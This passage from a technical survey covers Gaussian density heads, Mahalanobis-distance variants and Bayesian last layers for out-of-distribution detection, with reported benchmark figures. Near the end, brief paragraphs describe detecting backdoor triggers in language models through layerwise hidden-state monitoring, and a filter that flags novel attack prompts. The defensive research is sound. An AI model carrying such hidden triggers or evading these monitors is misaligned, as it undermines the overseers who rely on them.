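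Distance constraints remain a common choice. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), which models many related outputs at once, identifies feature collapse as the danger and uses a residual network with spectral normalization to counter it.

Some problems allow a more specific constraint. In *Sound Field Estimation Using Deep Kernel Learning Regularized by the Wave Equation*, Sundström, Koyama and Jakobsson (2024) predict the sound at points between microphones, and require the predicted field to obey the wave equation at randomly chosen points in space and time. In simulations, this lowered the normalised squared error from −6.09 to −6.53 decibels, or from about 25% to 22%. The gain is modest, and the method needs a known linear equation that the answer must satisfy, but image classification has no such equation.

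### Changing the objective

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores how well the model predicts some of the labels after it has seen the first $m$:

$$\log p(y_{m+1},\dots,y_N \mid y_1,\dots,y_m) = \log p(y) - \log p(y_1,\dots,y_m)$$

The conditional objective leaves out the scores for the first few labels because we care about a model's predictions after it has seen data. This is a sensible correction for a badly chosen prior, but it is less clear that it prevents over-correlation. In the two-point example with labels (1, 1), the score for the second label given the first rises from −0.50 at $\rho = 0$ to 1.61 at $\rho = 0.99$. The full marginal likelihood rises by the same 2.1 nats, because the score for the first label does not depend on $\rho$. Training on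 the conditional objective also still uses the labels the network has to predict, so the network can memorise them.

Lotfi and colleagues report that the conditional marginal likelihood helps deep kernels, mainly by reducing underfitting. In a thesis, Ober objects that they trained for only 100 gradient steps, far too few to reach the optimum of either objective. The toy experiment above took 10,000. Ober is not a neutral party, but the objection seems right, because comparing half-trained models reveals little about the models each objective would eventually produce. The conditional version also requires choosing how many labels to condition on.

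*Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (2023) keeps the deep kernel but adds a second Gaussian process as a guide. The guide is the process that a neural network approaches at initialization as its layers become infinitely wide. A recursive formula gives its kernel without trained features, so it has no features to collapse. This requires computing a second kernel. The method's success depends on the quality of the guide, and a fixed kernel may measure the similarity between images poorly.

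In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) change both the objective and the length scale. They predict how 86 nerve cells in a mouse retina respond to images by training one extractor on 490 synthetic cells, freezing it, and then fitting a small linear layer and a GP to each real cell. They had hoped that training on many tasks would prevent collapse by itself, as earlier work suggested, but it didn't always.

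They solved the problem with three changes. A narrow prior keeps the length scale close to its initial value. They compute that initial value only once, from the median distance between features, instead of for each batch of tasks. Finally, they no longer train the extractor to maximise the marginal likelihood. For each synthetic cell, they give the GP 5% of the responses and train the extractor to maximise the log probability of the other 95%, calculated without the noise variance.

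Leaving the noise variance out of the score penalizes false confidence more heavily. In the two-point example with $\rho = 0.99$, a GP conditioned on a label of 1 at the first point predicts 0.98 at the second. If the second point's true label is −1, the data-fit part of the score is about −50 with the noise variance and −66 without it. The difference grows when the learned noise is large, because large noise can mask how small the GP's variance for the underlying function has become.

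This part of the recipe suits synthetic data, in which a formula determines the responses without noise. With real labels, the same objective would penalise the model for failing to predict random errors. Zakirov and Tkačik call their explanation of the three changes preliminary, and they base it on what they observed during development, not on experiments that measured the effect of each change separately.

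They do report better predictive densities on the real cells than an ordinary GP achieves. Training the extractor took only about four hours on a single graphics card, but the method also needs a large supply of related tasks, which is harder to meet. It is also a regression method, so a classifier would need an approximation for the softmax to use the same objective. The length-scale changes would be easier to carry over, because they need neither extra tasks nor Gaussian labels.

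## Training a Bayesian Gaussian discriminant head with a variational bound

The Gaussian discriminant heads described so far use features from a network trained with a softmax, and nothing in that training makes each class's features Gaussian. Training the network and the Gaussian head together could make them Gaussian, but maximising the GDA likelihood, the obvious objective, makes the features collapse.

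### Why maximising feature density fails

GDA chooses its means and covariances to maximise the average of $\log p(y \mid z) + \log p(z)$ over the training data. This works while the features are fixed, but an extractor trained on the same objective can raise it without improving classification, by shrinking the features. If the extractor halves every feature, the fitted means and standard deviations halve too, so every Mahalanobis distance and class probability stays the same, but the density doubles along each feature. With 640 features, the log density of every example rises by $640 \log 2$, or 444 nats. The extractor can keep shrinking the features indefinitely, so the objective has no maximum. A density over the inputs would include a correction for how much the extractor shrinks volumes, but that correction exists only for invertible extractors.

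The classifier is harmed because the density term can outweigh the class-probability term. If the network merges three equally common classes into one point, the log class probability falls by at most $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats, per example, while the density can increase without limit. Shrinking the features without merging classes would leave the classifier intact.

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026), in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, demonstrated this with a small network and 20,000 synthetic points from three Gaussian classes. Two of the classes merged, the determinant of the shared covariance fell to about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, and test accuracy was 66.6%. If the classes are equally common, a classifier gets that score by recognising one class and guessing between the other two. Estimating the means and covariance from each batch instead of learning them by gradient descent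 gave the same test accuracy.

The remedy fixes the class means at equal distances from one another and reduces the covariance to a single variance $\sigma^2$. Test accuracy on the synthetic data rose to 99.4%, and on three image datasets it was about the same as with a softmax head. LeNet-5 also used fixed class targets, for a similar reason.

The likelihood no longer has degenerate solutions in which classes merge, but it still has another kind, contrary to what Bolatov and colleagues conclude. A network that places every training example exactly on its class mean can raise the likelihood without limit by sending $\sigma^2$ to zero. It would classify the training data perfectly, but its probabilities and densities would be far too sharp for new inputs. The synthetic run stopped after three epochs, too few to show whether this happens.

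### Training on the class posterior

Dropping $\log p(z)$ from the objective leaves $\log p(y \mid z)$, which can't exceed zero and doesn't change when the features and the class Gaussians shrink together. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built a Gaussian mixture loss on this idea in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*. They compute the class posterior from one Gaussian per class and train the network and the Gaussians on the posterior's cross-entropy.

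This loss alone doesn't make the features Gaussian, because it depends only on their relative distances to the classes. In the example with class means at +2 and −2 and variance 1, a training input of the first class at $z = 10$ has a loss of about $e^{-40}$, so training barely moves it toward its class mean.

One of the two corrections Wan and colleagues add is the negative log density of the features under the correct class, with a weight of about 0.1. With an identity covariance, this term equals centre loss plus a constant. With a learned covariance, it also restores the reward for shrinking, which is weaker than before but still unbounded.

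The other correction is a margin, which multiplies the squared distance to the correct class by $1 + \alpha$ during training. With $\alpha = 1$, an input of the class at +2 counts as correctly classified only between 0.34 and 11.7. The margin therefore pulls in features far out on the correct side as well as those near the boundary. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) points out that the margin does this without changing the distance between the class means.

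On handwritten digits, the error rate was 0.68% with softmax, 0.49% with the Gaussian mixture loss and 0.39% with the margin added. Wan and colleagues used much smaller margins for datasets with more classes, down to $\alpha = 0.01$ for ImageNet, because a large margin makes training harder. They also proposed refusing to classify low-density inputs, such as adversarial images.

### A distribution over class means

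Variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL), the method of Harrison and colleagues, come in two forms for classification. The generative form is a Gaussian discriminant head that also trains on the class posterior, but it replaces each class mean with a probability distribution. The model is

$$\rho \sim \text{Dirichlet}, \qquad \mu_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, sI), \qquad y \sim \rho, \qquad z \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma)$$

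Here $\rho$ is the list of class frequencies, and the Dirichlet is a distribution over such lists. All classes share the noise covariance $\Sigma$. Counting the labels gives the exact posterior over $\rho$, with a parameter $\alpha_c$ that equals the prior's value plus the number of examples in class $c$. For each mean, training learns a Gaussian $q(\mu_c) = \mathcal{N}(m_c, S_c)$. Averaging over these distributions gives

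$$p(z \mid c) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, m_c,\, \Sigma + S_c), \qquad p(c) = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities in closed form. The only difference from GDA with a shared covariance is $S_c$, which widens the distribution of a class whose mean is uncertain.

Suppose a single feature has noise variance 1 and its class mean has prior variance 10. After $n$ examples, exact Bayesian updating gives the mean a variance of $1/(1/10 + n)$. This variance is 0.476 for a rare class with 2 examples and 0.001 for a common class with 1,000, so the predictive variances are 1.48 and 1.00. For an input 3 units from a class's estimated mean, the squared distance divided by the predictive variance is 6.1 for the rare class and 9.0 for the common one. The smaller value for the rare class is sensible because its true mean may well be closer to the input than the estimate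 is.

The same widening causes errors far from the data. Suppose the rare class has mean −2, the common class has mean +2, and their frequencies are set equal, as a designer might do if both are expected to be equally common in use. The model then predicts the common class only between 0.13 and about 21. Above that range it predicts the rare class, although the rare class's mean is farther away, and at $z = 30$ the log-odds for the rare class are 45. Using the counted frequencies would only move the upper crossover to about 22. Because $S_c$ does not depend on the input, the class probabilities are overconfident far from the data, as in GDA with unequal covariances. A user therefore still needs the total density to detect such inputs. Its logarithm at $z = 30$ is about −349.

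The discriminative form of VBLL keeps the linear softmax head and puts a Gaussian on each class's weight vector, which amounts to Bayesian logistic regression on the features. It behaves differently far from the data. Scaling the features by a factor $r$ scales both the mean and the standard deviation of a logit difference by $r$. With a mean of $2r$ and a standard deviation of $r$, the averaged confidence tends to 0.977 as $r$ grows, rather than to 1 or back to 0.5.

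### The bound, term by term

For $N$ training examples, Harrison and colleagues prove that the log marginal likelihood of the labels, divided by $N$, is at least $\mathcal{L} - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$, where

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \log \mathcal{N}(z_i; m_{y_i}, \Sigma) - \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1} S_{y_i}) + C_i - \log \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathcal{N}(z_i; m_k, \Sigma + S_k) \Big]$$

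The first term is the log density of the features under the correct class, with the mean at its current estimate. Training on this term moves the features and the mean closer together. The trace term corrects for uncertainty in that mean and is larger when $S$ is large compared with the noise. $C_i$ is $\psi(\alpha_{y_i}) - \psi(\alpha_*) + \log\alpha_*$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function and $\alpha_*$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$. It depends only on the class counts, so it contributes no gradient and can be left out of the code.

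The last term subtracts the log density under all classes together, which pushes the features away from the wrong classes. It also removes the reward for shrinking, because if the features, means and standard deviations all halve, the first and last terms rise by the same amount and $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't change. The KL penalty keeps the distributions of the means near their prior, which helps fix the scale.

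The marginal likelihood couples the training examples because they share unknown means. With $q$ as a distribution over those means, each example's term in the bound depends only on its own features and the current parameters. The average over a minibatch is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\mathcal{L}$, and unlike DUE's bound, it requires no Monte Carlo sampling.

The derivation starts from the standard evidence lower bound, which would be tight if $q$ were the true posterior. This bound contains the expected logarithm of a sum over classes, which has no closed form. Harrison and colleagues replace it with the logarithm of the expected sum, which is never smaller. Because the bound subtracts this term, the replacement makes it looser, and this added gap remains unless the means are known exactly.

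The gap is easiest to see for an input so far from the other classes that the true log probability of its label is 0. Without the class-count terms, the bound for the rare class in the example is −0.04 at the class mean and −0.69 two units away, while for the common class it is only −0.002 at two units. The looseness of the bound therefore pulls features towards the means of poorly known classes, much as centre loss would.

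### Training modes, cost and priors

Joint training updates the network weights, $m_c$, $S_c$ and $\Sigma$ together by gradient descent on the bound, with ordinary weight decay on the network weights. Post-training freezes a trained network and uses the same bound to train only the head. The third mode also places a Gaussian distribution over the network weights. It samples those weights, applies the closed-form bound to the head for each sample and averages the results. This is less noisy than sampling the head too, but prediction also requires several samples. In the image experiments, only one linear layer before the head had uncertain weights, so the 10 samples at test time could share the rest of the computation.

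With full covariances, the generative form would have to factorise $\Sigma + S_k$ for every class at each step. Harrison and colleagues therefore restrict both matrices to be diagonal, which makes the computation proportional to the number of features times the number of classes, as in a linear head. On CIFAR-10, a training step took 0.364 seconds with the generative form, compared with 0.338 for the discriminative form and 0.321 for softmax. Joint training could in principle lead the extractor to produce the uncorrelated features that a diagonal covariance assumes, but this can't happen if the extractor is frozen.

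Harrison and colleagues found that a standard normal prior on the means worked reasonably well in their experiments. The prior on $\Sigma$ needs more care in the generative form because it controls how tightly each class concentrates, and it interacts with weight decay. For a single feature with precision $v$, the inverse of its noise variance, this prior adds a penalty proportional to $m v - \tilde\nu \log v$. The penalty is smallest at a noise variance of $m / \tilde\nu$ and grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Harrison and colleagues suggest choosing this target variance and the penalty's strength separately. In their two-moons demonstration, they set $m$ to 1 and $\tilde\nu$ to 257, giving a target variance of about 0.004. They also had to clip large gradients, because a small noise variance makes the loss very sensitive to small changes in the features.

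### Classification and OOD results

Harrison and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalization, with three runs per method. The table gives accuracy, negative log likelihood (lower is better) and AUROC. "Refitted" means they kept the trained network but estimated a new covariance for each class from its features. The last-layer Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained softmax layer.

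| Method | Accuracy (%) | Neg. log likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.8 | 0.183 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| SNGP | 95.7 | 0.149 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 96.3 | 0.133 | 0.965 | 0.898 |
| Discriminative, joint | 96.4 | 0.160 | 0.969 | 0.900 |
| Discriminative, frozen network | 96.4 | 0.176 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Generative, joint | 96.3 | 0.174 | 0.925 | 0.804 |
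| Generative, joint, refitted | – | – | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| Generative, frozen network | 96.4 | 0.533 | 0.729 | 0.661 |
| Generative, uncertain weights | 95.9 | 0.229 | 0.917 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble | 96.4 | 0.124 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

The generative head classified well but detected unfamiliar images worse than softmax confidence did. The same was true for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the generative head had an AUROC of 0.767 on SVHN and softmax had 0.799. Harrison and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to the objective, which rewards predicting labels and gives only a weak signal for modelling the density. Wan and colleagues had added their density term for the same reason.

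Refitting the covariances raised the density score to the level of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, but no higher. The refitted head is close to ordinary GDA, so its results can be compared with those of Mukhoti and colleagues. Their softmax baseline for the same architecture was nearly identical, and GDA on that baseline's ordinary features reached 0.961 on SVHN and 0.909 on CIFAR-100. The two pipelines differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that joint training made the features better suited to a density score.

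The refitted covariances also made the class probabilities dramatically overconfident, so Harrison and colleagues advise against using these covariances to predict labels. A user therefore needs one covariance for classification and another for detection, much as DDU keeps a softmax layer alongside its density model.

The generative head did worst on a frozen network. A likely cause is that its covariance is diagonal and trained to predict labels, so it may not match the actual spread of the features. The features alone can't explain the result, because GDA with full covariances works well on features trained with a softmax. For a classifier that is already trained, fitting GDA directly is the better choice.

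The Bayesian treatment matters most when training data is scarce. Harrison and colleagues also classified film reviews as positive or negative, using features from the language model OPT-175B and between 10 and 25,000 training reviews. Both forms of VBLL had clearly better log likelihood and calibration than an ordinary network when the training set was small. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so by the formula above, uncertainty about a class mean adds only about 0.02% to the predictive variance.

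### Does minibatch noise prevent over-concentration?

Harrison and colleagues credit minibatch noise with keeping the jointly trained posterior from becoming too narrow, the danger described in the previous section. Their ablations don't test this explanation, because they vary the priors and the KL penalty weight but not the batch size.

In the discriminative form, cutting the KL penalty to a thousandth of its normal weight left the negative log likelihood on CIFAR-10 at 0.160. Minibatch noise may have regularised the model well enough without the penalty. Alternatively, the 50,000 training images may have already made the posterior so narrow that its exact width no longer affected the predictions.

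Comparing joint training with a frozen network gives a second, indirect check. If joint training caused over-concentration, freezing the network should help. For the discriminative form, freezing raised the negative log likelihood on CIFAR-10 from 0.160 to 0.176 but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 0.913 to 0.831. It also raised calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.040 to 0.063, so the evidence is mixed.

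The best outside evidence for small batches is the comparison of batch sizes in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. Larger batches often hurt plain networks there too, so the benefit of small ones isn't specific to Bayesian heads. Minibatch noise probably helps, but this is a side effect of the optimiser and isn't guaranteed. Harrison and colleagues found that two common optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, led to different uncertainty far from the data.

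Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, control the posterior's width directly. They assume that the ideal last-layer weights drift slightly between batches, which adds a small variance $q$ to the posterior at every step. If each batch contributes a precision $\lambda$, the posterior variance levels off near $\sqrt{q/\lambda}$ instead of shrinking to zero. With $q = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 100$, it levels off at 0.0001, as if the head were fitted to only about 10,000 examples. Their method uses a linear head, but class means also drift while the extractor trains, so the same assumption would suit a Gaussian discriminant head.

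### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Most later work uses the discriminative form. Hofman and colleagues chose it for their 2026 benchmark, although their software includes both forms. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) combines the discriminative form with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's weight matrices. *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (2024) uses a regression form to choose the next trial when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

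*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises VBLL for treating only the final linear layer as uncertain. A discriminative VBLL head can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features, so it can't represent uncertainty about a boundary's shape when data is sparse. The generative form allows curved boundaries, but it also treats the features as certain.

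Marković and colleagues compared discriminative VBLL with a softmax layer and temperature scaling, using frozen features from the largest of four DINOv3 image models. Across five classification tasks, the two differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and VBLL never had the better log likelihood. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar data, CIFAR-10, VBLL wrongly accepted 2.6% of SVHN images, compared with 3.2% for softmax and 0.8% for their own filter. The filter was also more accurate on all five tasks. The filter's variance can't explain the higher accuracy, because it rescales all of an input's class scores by the same factor, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Better average weights may therefore also account for part of the improvement in detection.

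## Using the heads on large pretrained models

A user who downloads a large pretrained model usually can't retrain it with a distance constraint, because training would cost too much and the original data may not be public, so the head has to use the features as they are. Heads can still work well with little or no constraint. The relative Mahalanobis distance did well on DINOv2 and CLIP features without one, and SNGP on BERT normalized only one layer. The generative VBLL head did badly on a frozen network, so the main option is to fit Gaussians directly to the features.

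With a pretrained network, a high score means only that an input is unlike the user's own data. For example, if the Gaussian is fitted to a shop's product photographs, a picture of a dog gets a high score even if the network was pretrained on millions of dog pictures.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A general-purpose network produces many features unrelated to the user's classes, and these can outweigh the useful ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the squared Mahalanobis distance of a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 into contributions from separate directions. CIFAR-10 images differed from CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total distance.

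Their remedy subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ computed from all training features without regard to class:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c d_c^2(z) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

A simulation in the same paper shows the effect with 1,024 independent features, each with standard deviation 0.25, and two classes that differ only in the first feature, with means at −1 and +1. OOD inputs have that feature centred on −3 or +3, which is eight standard deviations from the nearest class and adds 64 to the squared distance. But the squared distances of familiar inputs average 1,024 and typically vary by about 45, so the two groups overlap and the AUROC is only 83%. Subtracting the squared distance to the background Gaussian cancels the contributions of the other 1,023 features, because the class and background Gaussians are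 almost identical in those features. Familiar inputs then score around 0 and OOD inputs around 56, which raises the AUROC to 100%.

The subtraction can also cancel real evidence that an input is OOD. If an input deviates by ten standard deviations in a direction common to all classes, both distances increase by 100 and their difference doesn't change. The relative distance should therefore help more with near-OOD inputs than with far-OOD ones.

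The table gives AUROCs in percent for pretrained models, before and after fine-tuning on the familiar data. ViT is a vision transformer and BiT is a large ResNet. The last two rows use BERT-style models, one to recognise users' intents and one to classify bacteria from DNA sequences.

| Model | Familiar / OOD data | Frozen, plain | Frozen, relative | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
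| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 81.8 | – | – |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 91.2 | – | – |
| BERT | known / unknown intents | 75.5 | 92.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| BERT (DNA) | known / unknown bacteria | 48.5 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 72.0 |

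On frozen features, the relative distance gave a higher AUROC in every comparison, by 3 to 17 points. This advantage mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the features that don't distinguish the classes. Fine-tuning the ViT on CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC far more than switching to the relative distance did, so fine-tuning is the better first step where it is possible.

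The DNA task is the exception, and the plain distance was also unstable there. With a convolutional network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC reached 66% early in training and then fell to 53%, while test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy. A user who relies on the plain distance and picks the most accurate checkpoint could therefore get a worse detector without noticing.

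### Why feature length matters

The Gaussian fit tightly constrains the length (Euclidean norm) of the feature vectors. For a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length should average $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, with variance $4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu + 2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$. With 1,024 features of variance 1 and a mean of length 32, the typical length is 45 with a standard deviation of only 0.9, so nearly every feature vector in the class should have a length between 42 and 48.

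Real features often violate this. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that feature lengths in SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet transformer, varied much more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes.

For example, suppose there are 100 features and two equally common classes. Class A has a mean of length 100 and a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, while class B has a mean of length 300 and a standard deviation of 3. The pooled variance is $(1+9)/2 = 5$, so the average squared distance to the correct mean is $100 \times 1/5 = 20$ for class A and $100 \times 9/5 = 180$ for class B. Now suppose an OOD input deviates from class A's mean by 2 in every feature, twice that class's standard deviation. Its squared distance is $100 \times 4/5 = 80$, so it counts as more familiar than an ordinary member of class B.

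Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length,

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

and then computes the means, the pooled covariance and the distances from $\hat z$. In the example, both classes now have a standard deviation of about 0.01 per feature and an average squared distance of about 100. The OOD input scores about 390.

Müller and Hein also tested the effect of length directly, by rescaling only the features of the OOD images in SwinV2-B. The plain Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD image when they doubled the length of the features, but none when they halved it or shrank the features to the zero vector. Images of a single colour or simple noise tend to produce short feature vectors, which probably explains why the plain distance failed 14 of 17 tests on such images with a CLIP-pretrained ViT. With normalised features, it passed all 17.

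### Results on 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, averaged over five OOD sets.

| Model | Softmax confidence | Plain | Plain, normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
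| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 35.0 | 27.8 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 23.0 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 42.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 38.0 | 32.4 |
| EVA02-L | 27.0 | 19.7 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 46.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 54.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

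Normalisation improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions are ViTs trained with "augreg", a mix of augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already vary about as little as they would under a Gaussian. The contrastive ResNet-50 is at the opposite extreme, and without normalisation its detector accepted OOD images about as often as familiar ones.

The third exception is the ordinary ResNet-50. Normalisation lowered its error on the near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on the far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%. Feature length probably helped identify far-OOD images in this network, as Pearce and colleagues found for small residual networks. But Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often have longer features than ImageNet images, so feature length isn't a reliable signal in general.

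On average, the relative distance also did worse on far-OOD sets, as expected. Without normalisation, it lowered the near-OOD error from 62.5% to 58.8% but raised the far-OOD error from 29.1% to 30.5%. With normalisation, the plain and relative distances had similar errors on near-OOD sets (52.9% and 53.3%), but the plain distance had a clearly lower error on far-OOD sets (23.0% compared with 29.3%). Normalised features with the plain distance are therefore the better default for an ImageNet classifier.

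A third correction adjusts the covariance itself in response to new data. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), this raised a ResNet-18's average near-OOD AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8% and also improved the relative distance.

### Which layer of a vision model

The layer just before the classifier is the usual choice, and a good one for a detector that uses only one layer. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested individual layers of seven kinds of pretrained vision model and found that most did best with a layer at or near the end. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that an oracle with access to the OOD data could often pick a better hidden layer, but finds no layer that suits all cases and no simple rule for choosing a layer.

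Combining layers is more promising. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that, in deeper networks, Mahalanobis distances from several blocks give a better OOD signal than the last layer alone. It uses all 12 blocks and the final normalization layer of a ViT-B/16. Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector also combined layers, but needed OOD or adversarial examples to weight them.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layers from familiar images only. For each candidate set of layers, they average the layers' scores on each unlabelled familiar image and make a histogram of the averages. They keep the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, this lowered the average share of wrongly accepted OOD images from 42.3% to 30.7%. But on one of the four OOD sets, SUN (scene photographs), the share rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Low entropy only means that familiar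 images get similar scores, and unfamiliar images may get the same ones. The method uses softmax confidence at each layer, so it may work differently for Mahalanobis distances.

### What replaces the classes in text

A language model that writes summaries or answers has no list of classes in the usual sense, so the user has to decide what should count as familiar. Formally, the model classifies the next token (a word or part of a word), but a Gaussian for each token would mostly describe which word comes next.

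Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) treat the whole task as one class in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They average the final-layer hidden states over all tokens, then fit one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the reference outputs. For the relative distance, they subtract the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to general web text. Their main baseline is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens it generates.

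A summariser trained on BBC news was tested on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 for detecting these articles as unfamiliar, worse than chance, while the relative distance reached 0.83 on inputs and 0.96 on outputs. In translation, no score had an AUROC above 0.51 on legal texts. These texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set, which may explain why they were hard to detect.

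*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for prompts to language models, fits one Gaussian to each of two classes, safe and unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance. It flags a prompt as OOD if it is far from both classes, since such a prompt may be a new kind of attack.

A detector of false answers can use correct answers as its reference set. *LPDS* (2026) varies a reasoning problem without changing its logic, fits a Gaussian to the model's correct responses, and measures how far a new response lies from them.

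### Averaging over tokens

Averaging a text's token features can hide what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two features per token. Familiar texts have one token near $(1, 1)$ and one near $(-1, -1)$, while OOD texts have one near $(-1, 1)$ and one near $(1, -1)$. Both kinds average to $(0, 0)$, so no distance between averages can separate them.

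The method keeps the structure of the Mahalanobis distance, a sum of squared differences along directions $w_j$. For each direction, instead of averaging the tokens equally, it weights token $z_t$ in proportion to $\exp(\beta\, w_j^\top z_t)$, so tokens that point along $w_j$ count more. With $\beta = 0$ and as many directions as features, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. It learns the directions from familiar texts while the language model stays frozen.

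The table gives average AUROCs in percent for scores computed on the generated outputs. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to individual training texts.

| Score | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| Entropy | 79.3 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| AP-OOD | 96.4 | 77.4 |

Perplexity did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance in translation but much worse in summarization. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty. An article has many good summaries, so a model spreads its probability widely even on familiar input. Low probability is a clearer sign of unfamiliar input in translation, because a sentence has fewer good translations.

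The result for perplexity differed greatly between two similar models, though. On texts about information technology, Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 for perplexity, while the 2022 study reported 0.34. Both used the same architecture and English-French training data, but one trained for 100,000 steps and the other for 2 million. Anyone relying on perplexity should test it on the exact model in use.

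### Layers and tokens in language models

In decoder-only language models, which include most current chatbots, the final layer prepares the next token and may not be the best source of features. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors all layers. At the last token of the prompt, it measures how much each layer changes the hidden state, scores the change with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, and combines the scores using statistics from clean data.

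In that study, the strongest anomalies appeared in directions of low variance, whereas CIFAR-10 images stood out in directions of high variance. Dropping either kind of direction therefore means guessing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Two other methods apply Gaussian scores to models that take actions. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) predicts when a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model will fail, using a separate Mahalanobis distance for each token. Random network distillation, a learned alternative, performed about the same on most real-world tasks, so the paper recommends the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no training. *GEM* (2025) fits Gaussians to the embeddings of inputs to agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its baselines include the probability of the most likely output and the entropy over several candidate outputs.

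### Detecting false answers

A model can answer a familiar question falsely, so detecting errors is a harder test for a density score than detecting OOD prompts. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested error detection on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Gaussians fitted to averaged hidden states ranked answers about as well as chance on most datasets.

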